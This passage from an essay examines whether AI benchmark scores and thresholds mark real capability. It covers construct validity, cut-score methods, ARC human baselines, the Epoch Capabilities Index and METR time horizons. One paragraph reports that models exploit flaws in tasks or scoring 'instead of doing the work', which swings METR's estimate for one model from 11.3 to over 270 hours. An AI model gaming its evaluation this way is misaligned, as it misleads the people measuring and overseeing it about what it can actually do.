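Three important models were released during the period, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many reviewers considered a large step forward. He and colleagues looked for a rise in output after each release and could not separate it from the general growth in AI use. When they inserted a fake release in August 2025, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. The company's records don't show which model each developer used, so the new models may well have helped. But nobody could have dated their release from the output figures, even though the models stood out on benchmarks.

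More pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software. Developers under pressure to raise the count can split their work into smaller pieces, for example. He et al. found no sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the added work contained more new features and bug fixes. They could not measure whether customers benefited. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the cost of one widely used AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and its cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

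The extra code also needed checking. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company responded by handing much of the checking to AI:

| Share of pull requests | Early in the period | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
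| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. This measure would not detect code that works today but is hard to maintain.

A simple calculation shows how such a bottleneck limits the value of a better model. If a task takes up a share f of a project's time and AI makes that task s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

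1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes that part three times as fast. The whole project then goes 1.36 times as fast, since 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/3) = 1.36. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would go only 1.67 times as fast. However high AI scores on programming tests, the project can't exceed that limit unless the other 60% of the work also speeds up.

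Figures from CircleCI, which sells software for testing and releasing code, seem to show the same problem elsewhere. O'Reilly reports that automated test-and-build runs rose by 59%, while runs on the main version of the code fell by 7% for the median team. A few very active teams may account for most of the 59% rise, so the two figures don't necessarily describe the same companies.

People's own estimates of the benefit are much higher than most of these measurements. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made their tasks three times as fast. METR also asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

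AI can increase speed more than value because people use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive display of some data in ten minutes instead of a day, yet the display may hardly matter to the project. METR is also cautious about the answers it received on value. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and its own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group.

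### Missing ability or unused ability?

A model may do poorly at work, as on a test, because it lacks an ability or because the ability goes unused. The best way to tell which is to keep the model fixed and change the conditions it works in. Bean and colleagues did this by testing the same chatbots on their own and with members of the public. In the other studies the evidence is indirect, and often both explanations are partly right.

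| Study | Newest AI involved | Ability that seems to be missing | Ability that seems to go unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, maintainers' review | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Writing acceptable code at the first attempt | Possibly revising code after feedback, which METR did not test |
| Becker and colleagues, developers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reliable work in large projects with unwritten rules | Little sign of any; developers used AI too readily |
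| METR, second developer trial | Tools of late 2025 | Unclear, because developers held tasks back | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Bean and colleagues, medical decisions | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Getting the facts from untrained people and advising them consistently | Knowledge of the conditions |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | Correct DNA sequences and materials | Examining photographs, and probably answering better questions |
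| He and colleagues, company output | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not tested | Writing code faster than people can review it |

Whether a model lacks an ability or has one that goes unused matters a great deal for predictions, though it hardly matters to an employer who has to decide this month, because the work doesn't get done either way. A missing ability requires a better model, but a company can start using a neglected one by training staff, changing the harness or speeding up review. The model then becomes more useful while its benchmark scores stay the same. In the event study by He and colleagues, developers' output was about 1.5 times its pre-adoption level three months after they adopted AI, and about double the pre-adoption level after nine months. Newer models may explain some of the increase, but a benchmark threshold could not have identified the month when AI became worth its cost to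 their company.

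## What would justify drawing the line at a particular score?

Using a score as a threshold requires two separate justifications. The test has to measure the ability in question, a property psychologists call construct validity. There also has to be a reason to set the threshold at, say, 85% instead of 75% or 95%. Showing that the test is valid doesn't by itself provide that reason, and even a carefully chosen threshold is useless if the test measures something else.

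### How benchmark designers deal with validity

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then excluded papers that did not introduce a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each of the rest.

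| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used only items that were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an article for general readers, Bean and three co-authors explain that defining what a test measures has become harder, because older tests measured skills such as recognising handwritten digits, while newer ones are meant to measure "reasoning".

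Building a test from whatever questions are available can subtly distort it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can solve similar problems with awkward numbers.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review.

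The team applied its recommendations to GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, as a worked example. It judged the benchmark generally valid for measuring school maths, but wanted a clearer account of how such problems relate to logical reasoning in general. Many thresholds depend on the same kind of inference from a narrow task to a broad ability.

### What a test of reasoning would have to show

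Psychologists have argued for decades about what justifies inferring an ability from a test score. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2026) compares three of their answers and asks which suits language models.

The strictest account is the causal one, from the psychologist Denny Borsboom. It requires that an ability really exist in the test-taker and that differences in the ability cause differences in the scores. To validate a reasoning test, researchers would have to find the mechanism for reasoning inside a model and show that it produces the right answers. So far they have mostly found mechanisms for much narrower things, such as addition or facts about Paris. A supporter could reply that we should therefore stop claiming to measure reasoning in models. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive,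 because people find words like "reasoning" useful for predicting what a model will do.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account requires evidence for the conclusions people draw from a score. A company that uses a reasoning test to choose a model for filling in tax forms would need evidence that the scores predict success at that task. It would also have to consider the consequences of relying on the scores. Freiesleben objects that this account explains too little about what reasoning is.

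He prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines an ability by its place in a network of relations to tasks and other abilities. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported model of human mental abilities, and proceeding as follows:

1. Describe the network. Reasoning includes tasks such as continuing a sequence, judging a syllogism and planning several moves ahead. It should go together with good working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
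2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that independently built benchmarks of the same task agree.
3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and check across many models that it has the expected correlations with scores for other abilities.
4. If it doesn't, revise the benchmarks or the theory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

It is practical to check whether scores on different tests correlate, because researchers can give one model hundreds of tests, which few human volunteers would tolerate. But correlations across models are easy to find. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so two scores can rise together even if the tests measure unrelated abilities. Showing that reasoning is independent of some other ability would be a more demanding check.

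Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben answers that if a causal structure exists, it should produce the expected correlations, so checking for them is at least necessary. He also accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in language models than in people.

A more basic limitation of the nomological account is that correlations can't show where to set a threshold, since adding ten points to every model's score would leave them all unchanged. The inferential account is more useful here, because "this model has crossed the line" is a conclusion drawn from a score and needs its own evidence. Freiesleben regards the accounts as partly complementary, though.

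The evidence may also apply to one system and not to another. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that researchers have to validate a benchmark together with the system that takes it. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, a score of 76% meant something different for o3-preview than for a tiny network trained only on ARC data.

### Rankings and abilities

In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a 2026 workshop paper, Paul argues that a reliable test is enough to show that one model is better than another on that test, but claiming that a model can reason requires evidence that its success extends beyond the test. Paul predicts that rewording the questions will preserve the ranking of models, while changing the structure of the tasks will make scores collapse.

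On 264,761 paraphrased questions, the rankings had a correlation of more than 0.9. The measure, Kendall's τ, is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

so at 0.9, about 95% of the pairs of models keep their order. As evidence of collapse, Paul cites a fall from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3.

These two scores belong to different systems. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, while The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives 0.37% as the launch score of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The scores also measure different things, because ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the number of actions as well as on success. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much any one system's score dropped.

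GPT-5.6 Sol provides a fairer comparison. It scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of this fall came from the harness, but even with OpenAI's memory settings, the model reached only 38.3% on the public games. A harder test lowers people's scores too, though apparently by much less. The average tester scored about 60% on ARC-AGI-2 and, by OpenAI's estimate, 48% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. Paul's conclusion therefore holds despite the poor example, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the older puzzles greatly overstated how well it would handle unfamiliar ones.

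GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% less than six months after the launch, so the earlier near-zero scores did not reveal a lasting limit of language models. But Astra's score does not show whether the ability extends to the next new format.

Paul's other example is less dramatic. Scores fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, but the ranking stayed the same. A 16-point drop on a harder test is hardly a collapse, and it is hard to interpret because both benchmarks contain faulty tasks.

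Even a ranking can be unreliable. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* notes that rankings withstand distortions that don't depend on the model. Contamination often does depend on the model, since one developer's training data may contain far more of a test than another's.

### How examiners set a pass mark

Even if a test is valid, professional examiners have to decide where to set the pass mark, or cut score, and they have developed procedures for this. One of the best known is named after the American psychologist William Angoff, who described it in 1971.

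A panel of judges who know the profession first agrees on what a barely competent candidate is like, someone who should pass but only just. For each question, every judge estimates the probability that such a candidate would answer correctly. The cut score is the average of all these estimates:

cut score = sum of all estimates / (number of judges × number of questions)

Here is a small example with three judges and five questions:

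| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| 5 | 30% | 50% | 25% | 35% |
| Judge's cut score | 62% | 70% | 54% | 62% |

The panel's cut score is 62%, or 3.1 questions out of five, so a candidate would need four correct answers to pass. The three judges' cut scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, so the standard error of their average is 8/√3, or 4.6 points. A different panel could easily have chosen 57% or 67%. With twelve judges who disagreed to the same extent, the standard error would be 2.3 points.

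Real panels usually discuss their estimates, look at how actual candidates performed, and then revise them. The examining board may also raise the line if passing an incompetent candidate is worse than failing a competent one. The result still depends on judgement, but the board can explain where the number came from and how uncertain it is.

Applying this to AI is difficult because the judges have to imagine a machine that only just counts as generally intelligent, whereas experienced doctors have met many barely competent junior doctors. Models' abilities are also uneven. A model may answer question 5 correctly but get question 1 wrong, which people rarely do.

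Examiners can also test people whom supervisors have already judged competent or not competent, then draw the line at the score that best separates the two groups. The AI equivalent would need independent judgements of many models' work. METR's review by software maintainers is the right kind of evidence, but it covered only five models.

### Where 89.8% and 85% came from

The best-known AI thresholds are much less well supported. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated MMLU's expert figure of 89.8% rather than giving the test to experts. For subjects based on real exams, they used the 95th-percentile score of human test-takers, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exam. Where they had no such data, they made an educated guess.

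The figure therefore represents the top 5% of test-takers, not the minimum level of competence. To pass the US medical licensing exams, candidates have typically needed to answer only about 60% of the questions correctly. A model that scored 75% on those questions would be below the "expert" line but well above the usual passing score.

The 89.8% expert estimate also combines specialists in 57 subjects, and no single person knows them all. Someone who scored 89.8% in five subjects and matched the crowd workers' 34.5% in the other 52 would average about 39%. Almost any recent large language model would score higher on MMLU overall, though perhaps not in those five subjects.

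The faulty questions in MMLU make the line even less certain. An expert who answers 89.8% of sound questions correctly would score 84% if every faulty question were marked wrong. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so it would have passed that line nine months before Gemini Ultra.

The ARC Prize's 85% target has a more confused history. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* describes a 2021 study in which crowd workers attempted 40 tasks from ARC's training set. On average, about 84% of them solved each task, which became the usual estimate of human performance. When the competition opened in 2024, the organisers presented the 85% target as the human average on the public evaluation set.

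ARC Prize's *Day 1 update* admits that this was wrong, because the published studies had used only the easier training tasks. The organisers corrected the description but kept the 85% figure. They may have had other reasons for choosing it, but the one they had given no longer applied.

A larger study, *H-ARC* (2024), soon covered all 800 public tasks. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a forum post, cites the study's averages for 1,729 crowd workers as 76% on the training set and 64% on the evaluation set. The prize target was therefore about 21 points above the average on the public evaluation tasks. It was probably even further above the average on the private tasks used for the prize, since Chollet and colleagues say these are generally harder.

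*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people who tested the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, well above the 85% target. The target therefore matched neither an average person nor a very good solver.

The same report estimates that a method already in use could reach 85% by generating about 100 million programs for each puzzle, at a cost of several million dollars. Reaching the target that way would have been little evidence of a new ability. The competition ruled it out by limiting computing to the equivalent of about $10 per entry, so the threshold's meaning depended largely on that limit. When the organisers moved the competition to ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, they kept the 85% target, although the tasks and the human results had changed.

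### Which people count as the human baseline?

ARC Prize (2025) announced that every task in ARC-AGI-2 had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. This was a condition for including a task, so the claim that humans can solve 100% of the benchmark was bound to be true. It does not show how many tasks any one person could solve.

The Decoder reports that the average tester scored 60%, while "a panel of 10 experts" scored 100%. But Chollet and colleagues describe the testers as non-experts from the general public, with between two and ten attempting each task. They also report that people solved 66% of the separate test grids they attempted, or 75% when results are grouped by task, so there are several possible scores for "the average tester".

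Combining people raises the result considerably. If each of ten people has probability p of solving a task, the chance that at least two succeed is

P = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹

Ten people who could each solve only 30% of the tasks would together appear to solve 85% of them if a task counted as solved when at least two people succeeded. This combined score resembles a model's pass@10 on HumanEval, which requires only one success in ten attempts.

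The gap is also wide on ARC-AGI-3, where each game was completed by at least two people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players completed the game in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI estimated the average score of 48% from records of these attempts. That score differs from the completion rate because it also reflects partly completed games and extra actions.

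Only players who completed a level count towards its baseline, so in the game that two of 14 people finished, the baseline for the last level depends on those two. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's result but switched to the median, partly because a lucky early choice could set the baseline at an unreasonably low number of actions. The scoring changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

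The averages may also understate what people can do. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although players had about 20 minutes per game. Most of their pay didn't depend on finishing games, so giving up on a hard one cost them little. The foundation excluded people who obviously made little effort, but more patient or better-paid players might have scored well above 48%.

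The possible human lines are far apart:

| Human standard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tester | 64% on public evaluation tasks | 60%, or up to 75% by another count | About 48% on public games |
| Best results of individual testers | 97% and 98% on private tasks | Not reported here | Not reported here |
| Tasks solved by someone in a small group | 98.8% of public tasks | 100%, by at least two people | 100%, by at least two people |

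Whether a model counts as above human level can depend on whether its score is compared with the average tester's or with the group result. Gemini 3 Deep Think's 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 was far above the average but below the group result. The same was true of Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, although the human average there comes from different games.

The appropriate standard depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model does better than a typical untrained person, the comparison should be with the average of people who are trying hard. Chollet's criterion for AGI is whether any tasks remain that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, so the group result seems closer to what he needs. But a game that only two of 14 people finish is not easy for ordinary people.

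### Lines that don't depend on people

Some lines have a statistical justification. Chollet and colleagues generally disregard scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, because a model can reach them through chance patterns in a few puzzles. This threshold marks where scores start to be informative and does not represent a level of human ability.

For practical use, the line can come from the costs of success and failure, like the two-thirds in the earlier example of an office task. If a success saves G hours and a failure costs L hours, the break-even success rate is

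p = L / (G + L)

If each success saves one hour, as in that example, but each failure wastes nine hours instead of two, the line rises to 90%. An employer can defend either figure without deciding what counts as human level, and can recalculate it when the hours saved or wasted change.

The success rate in this formula has to be the rate in real work, which may differ greatly from the benchmark score. In METR's review, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that passed the automated tests. If that share stayed the same for better models, even a model that scored 100% would produce acceptable work only about half the time. An employer who needed acceptable work two-thirds of the time could not draw the line at any score on that benchmark.

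## Do combined measures mark transitions better than single tests?

A single benchmark can mislead because of faulty questions, leaked answers, an unusual harness or a badly placed line. Combining many benchmarks should cancel some of these errors, depending on how much the errors have in common. Suppose that n tests are equally noisy, each with standard deviation σ, and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average is then

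σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If the errors of 38 tests are unrelated, their average is about six times as precise as a single test. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the average is less than twice as precise, and adding more tests would hardly help. Training on exam-style problems could cause correlated errors by raising scores on all the benchmarks, whereas a wrong answer key affects only one.

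### Linking models that took different tests

The best-known combined measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single estimate of a model's ability fitted to its results on many benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Most models had been tested on only a few of the benchmarks, so a plain average would not have worked. The data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

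The index applies an item response model to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The new term, the slope α, determines how fast the score rises around 50%, where capability equals difficulty. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible.

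Two models can be compared through a third even if they have no test in common. Suppose all slopes are 1, an old model scores 50% on test X, and a new model scores 50% on test Y. A third model scored 73% on X and 27% on Y. Its capability is therefore one unit above X's difficulty and one unit below Y's, so Y is two units harder than X. The new model is two units more capable than the old one, although both scored 50%.

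This comparison depends entirely on the third model. If its developer had trained it heavily on X, the gap between the other two would appear too large. More overlap reduces this risk, and Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

The formula uses only differences between C and D, so adding 10 to all of them changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers therefore had to choose a zero and a unit. They gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The current index, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 150 means only "as capable as GPT-5".

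The slopes help explain why single tests give such different impressions of progress. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. In WeirdML, models must write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

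If the leading models keep improving at their recent rate of 14 points a year, their scores will rise from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. Someone watching only ARC-AGI would therefore probably report a leap in capability.

### A change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. The analysis used the 17 models that set a record on release between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted a line with one bend to their scores:

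ECI = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero until the breakpoint τ, so the slope is b before it and b + c afterwards. The analysts tried 5,000 dates for τ and kept the one with the smallest squared errors. That date was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose by 85%, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more adjustable numbers. After a penalty for those extra numbers, the bend was still favored by a factor of 13.5 on one common criterion and 5.7 on another. The size and date of the speed-up are less certain. When the analysts repeated the fit on random resamples of the data, 90% of the results gave a speed-up between 1.3 and 3.1 times and a date between March 2023 and August 2024.

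The first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, just after that range ends. The formula may explain the early date, because it requires the two lines to meet at the breakpoint. If reasoning models caused a sudden step upwards, a line that cannot jump would have to start bending earlier.

Later work supports this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later models. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall. In the figures Epoch AI published in September 2026, the two lines are 4.7 points apart on the day o1-preview appeared, a gap equal to about four months of progress at the newer pace.

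Models can pass a threshold score while improving at a steady rate, and the date they pass it depends on where someone set the threshold. Comparing slopes can identify a breakpoint, where the rate of improvement changes, without setting a threshold or knowing what a score of 130 means. But a breakpoint doesn't show what any particular model can do, and it becomes visible only after several more models have come out.

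A detected acceleration can also be a false alarm. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data, counting an acceleration when the later slope was at least twice the earlier one. With moderate noise, the method detected a real doubling of the slope within two or three months. When there was no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. Even if it detected 90% of real accelerations, a positive result would raise a 50% prior probability of acceleration only to about 70%. On the real data, the later slope was 1.95 times the earlier one, so the 2024 speed-up fell just short of their threshold.

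The April 2026 study provides better evidence because it used several measures. Progress had sped up on the ECI, on METR's time horizon and on an index of mathematics tests, but not on WeirdML. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers may not have trained for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which progress sped up mostly involve programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can train models on the results. The 2024 change may therefore have been much smaller in other kinds of work.

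### The index since then

The record has stayed close to a straight line since September 2024:

| Date | Record model | ECI | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 165.3 |

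Epoch AI fitted this trend, 14 points a year, to data from before Astra's release, so the last value is a real prediction, with a 90% range from 162 to 171. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 looked like a leap, but its score on the index was about what the trend predicted for the next record.

The index shows even less of the earlier rise on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 on the index and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, a difference well within the margin of error. But on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as Sol. If Opus 5 had gained a new ability to learn unfamiliar games, an average over dozens of tests would have hidden it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

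Combined measures can also disagree. In November 2026, Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but scored three points lower on the Artificial Analysis index. The two measures use different tests and combine them differently.

Another problem with setting a threshold on the ECI is that old scores change. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, and in mid-2026 it added seven more benchmarks. GPT-5.2 had 152.0 points in the data behind the 2025 analysis and 153.3 in the September 2026 edition, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1. If the threshold had been 153, GPT-5.2 would have crossed it months after its release, though the model had not changed.

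### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR's time horizon avoids arbitrary points by using time. METR finds out how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people t hours, the model's chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how fast success declines as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The model then succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes. An employer who needs reliable work should look at the second figure, although reports usually lead with the first.

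A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and it can't necessarily do half of all two-hour jobs, because horizons vary between sets of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on METR's own tasks, according to the table that Epoch AI reproduces from METR's earlier edition. It was far shorter on SWE-bench Verified, even when scored by the automated tests.

The index also predicts the horizon fairly well. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with both measures to fit a formula that predicts the horizon from the index, then tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, while the median single benchmark explained 62%. This is some of the best evidence that combining tests helps. FrontierMath alone did better, at 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a measured horizon.

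METR has few tasks that take people many hours, so it has little evidence for estimating the longest horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, the same earlier edition gave a horizon of 4.8 hours, with a plausible range from under two hours to over 20. METR treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The estimates also depend on the fitted curve. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculation, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%.

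Cheating can have a much larger effect. A model may exploit a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. METR published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how such attempts are counted: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The lowest comes from counting cheating as failure and the highest from counting it as success. At one doubling every four months, the gap between these two is about a year and a half of progress. A threshold at a 40-hour working week would fall between the first two values, so whether the model had crossed it would depend on how cheating was counted.

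Newer measurements have not solved this problem. A presentation by the group Globaia citing METR's work from November 2026 still ends the horizon curve in April, at roughly 17 hours. It also reports METR's estimate, from an assessment of Anthropic, that progress at one company has about doubled. The benchmark trend in that assessment comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI and includes unreleased models, so outsiders cannot fully check it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

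### Is there one general ability?

A single number summarizes several tests well only if a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. Psychologists found this pattern in people more than a century ago and called the common factor g. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for it in AI models using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores, called the first component, that captures the most variation between models. With five tests, the first component would explain 100% of the variance if they all measured exactly the same thing, and about 20% in a large sample if they were unrelated.

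The paper used results for 19 models on MMLU, HumanEval, GSM8k, the competition problems of MATH and the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The first component explained 90% of the variance in scores, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. Some of this is because newer models are better at everything. After Krakauer removed each test's trend over time, the first component still explained 77%, so models that did well for their date on one test usually did well for their date on the others.

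The "fall" in the title comes from dividing the models by period and using four of the tests:

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor weakened as reasoning models began to specialise. But the last figure depends on only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. With four models and four unrelated tests, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance by chance. When he instead added models one by one to the whole sample, the first component always explained at least 90%. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and fell only slightly, to 93.3%, by the end.

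He also subtracted the general factor from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between tests were then negative, and the average was −0.24, which he interprets as specialisation masked by the general factor. Arithmetic almost guarantees such an average, because when five tests contribute equally to a factor, removing it leaves remainders that add up to zero for every model, and their average correlation has to be about −1/4. Which correlations stayed positive is more informative. MATH and GPQA still rose and fell together, and so did GSM8k and HumanEval, which may reflect a difference between hard reasoning and routine execution.

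Specialisation also appears in the errors of the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. They cite Greg Burnham's analysis of essentially the same data, which found a second component that he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

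Even a strong general factor may not measure a general ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. Larger models do better on almost every test, so a method that doesn't account for size will find a common factor whether or not the tests share any skill.

In his structured capabilities model, size influences several capabilities, which in turn produce the benchmark scores, with some measurement error. He fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining capabilities predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than those from an existing method based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size.

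This is a good reason not to call the ECI a measure of general intelligence, but it matters less for judging whether AI has advanced, because a larger model that does better at everything has improved. Size also can't easily explain the change of pace in 2024, which Epoch AI associates with more computation while the model answers, heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and written reasoning.

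### Can a scale without natural units show acceleration?

The forum post *General capability* makes a more basic objection, that no measure of capability has meaningful intervals, so a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. It compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the intervals, so going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase as going from 85 to 100. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI, but that other things people care about needn't rise in proportion.

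The objection is a serious problem for claims about pace. Changing the scale's zero or unit does not affect the ratio of two slopes, but stretching part of the scale does. If a point below the April 2024 level represented 1.85 times as much progress as a point above it, the acceleration would disappear, although every model would keep its rank.

The data give some reason to reject that stretched scale. On the ECI, each point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Benchmarks with mid-range scores both before and after April 2024 can test this, because their results would no longer follow the same smooth curve if the scale were stretched. Other benchmarks provide little evidence, since a different slope would offset the stretching.

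Some findings depend only on the order of the scores. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7, while GPT-4.5, a conventional model released two months later, scored 137.6. Any scale that preserves the order would still put o1 ahead, so the claim that reasoning models overtook conventional ones is safer than the claim that progress nearly doubled in speed, which depends on the intervals between scores.

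Time horizons provide a second check because they are measured in hours, which have a meaning outside the model behind the index. Ho and colleagues cite METR's finding that the doubling time of these horizons may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024, which would make growth 1.75 times as fast. The index's scale could not have produced that result, although the choice of tasks might have.

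*General capability* also points out that benchmarks are partly products of the models they measure. Designers discard tests that have become too easy, and developers train for the new ones. If developers began to focus on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks, many scores could accelerate together without other abilities accelerating as much. Neither better units nor more tests of the same kind would fix this. Evidence from tasks that developers don't target would help. WeirdML, the only measure in the April 2026 study that may consist of such tasks, showed no speed-up.

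### Profiles instead of one number

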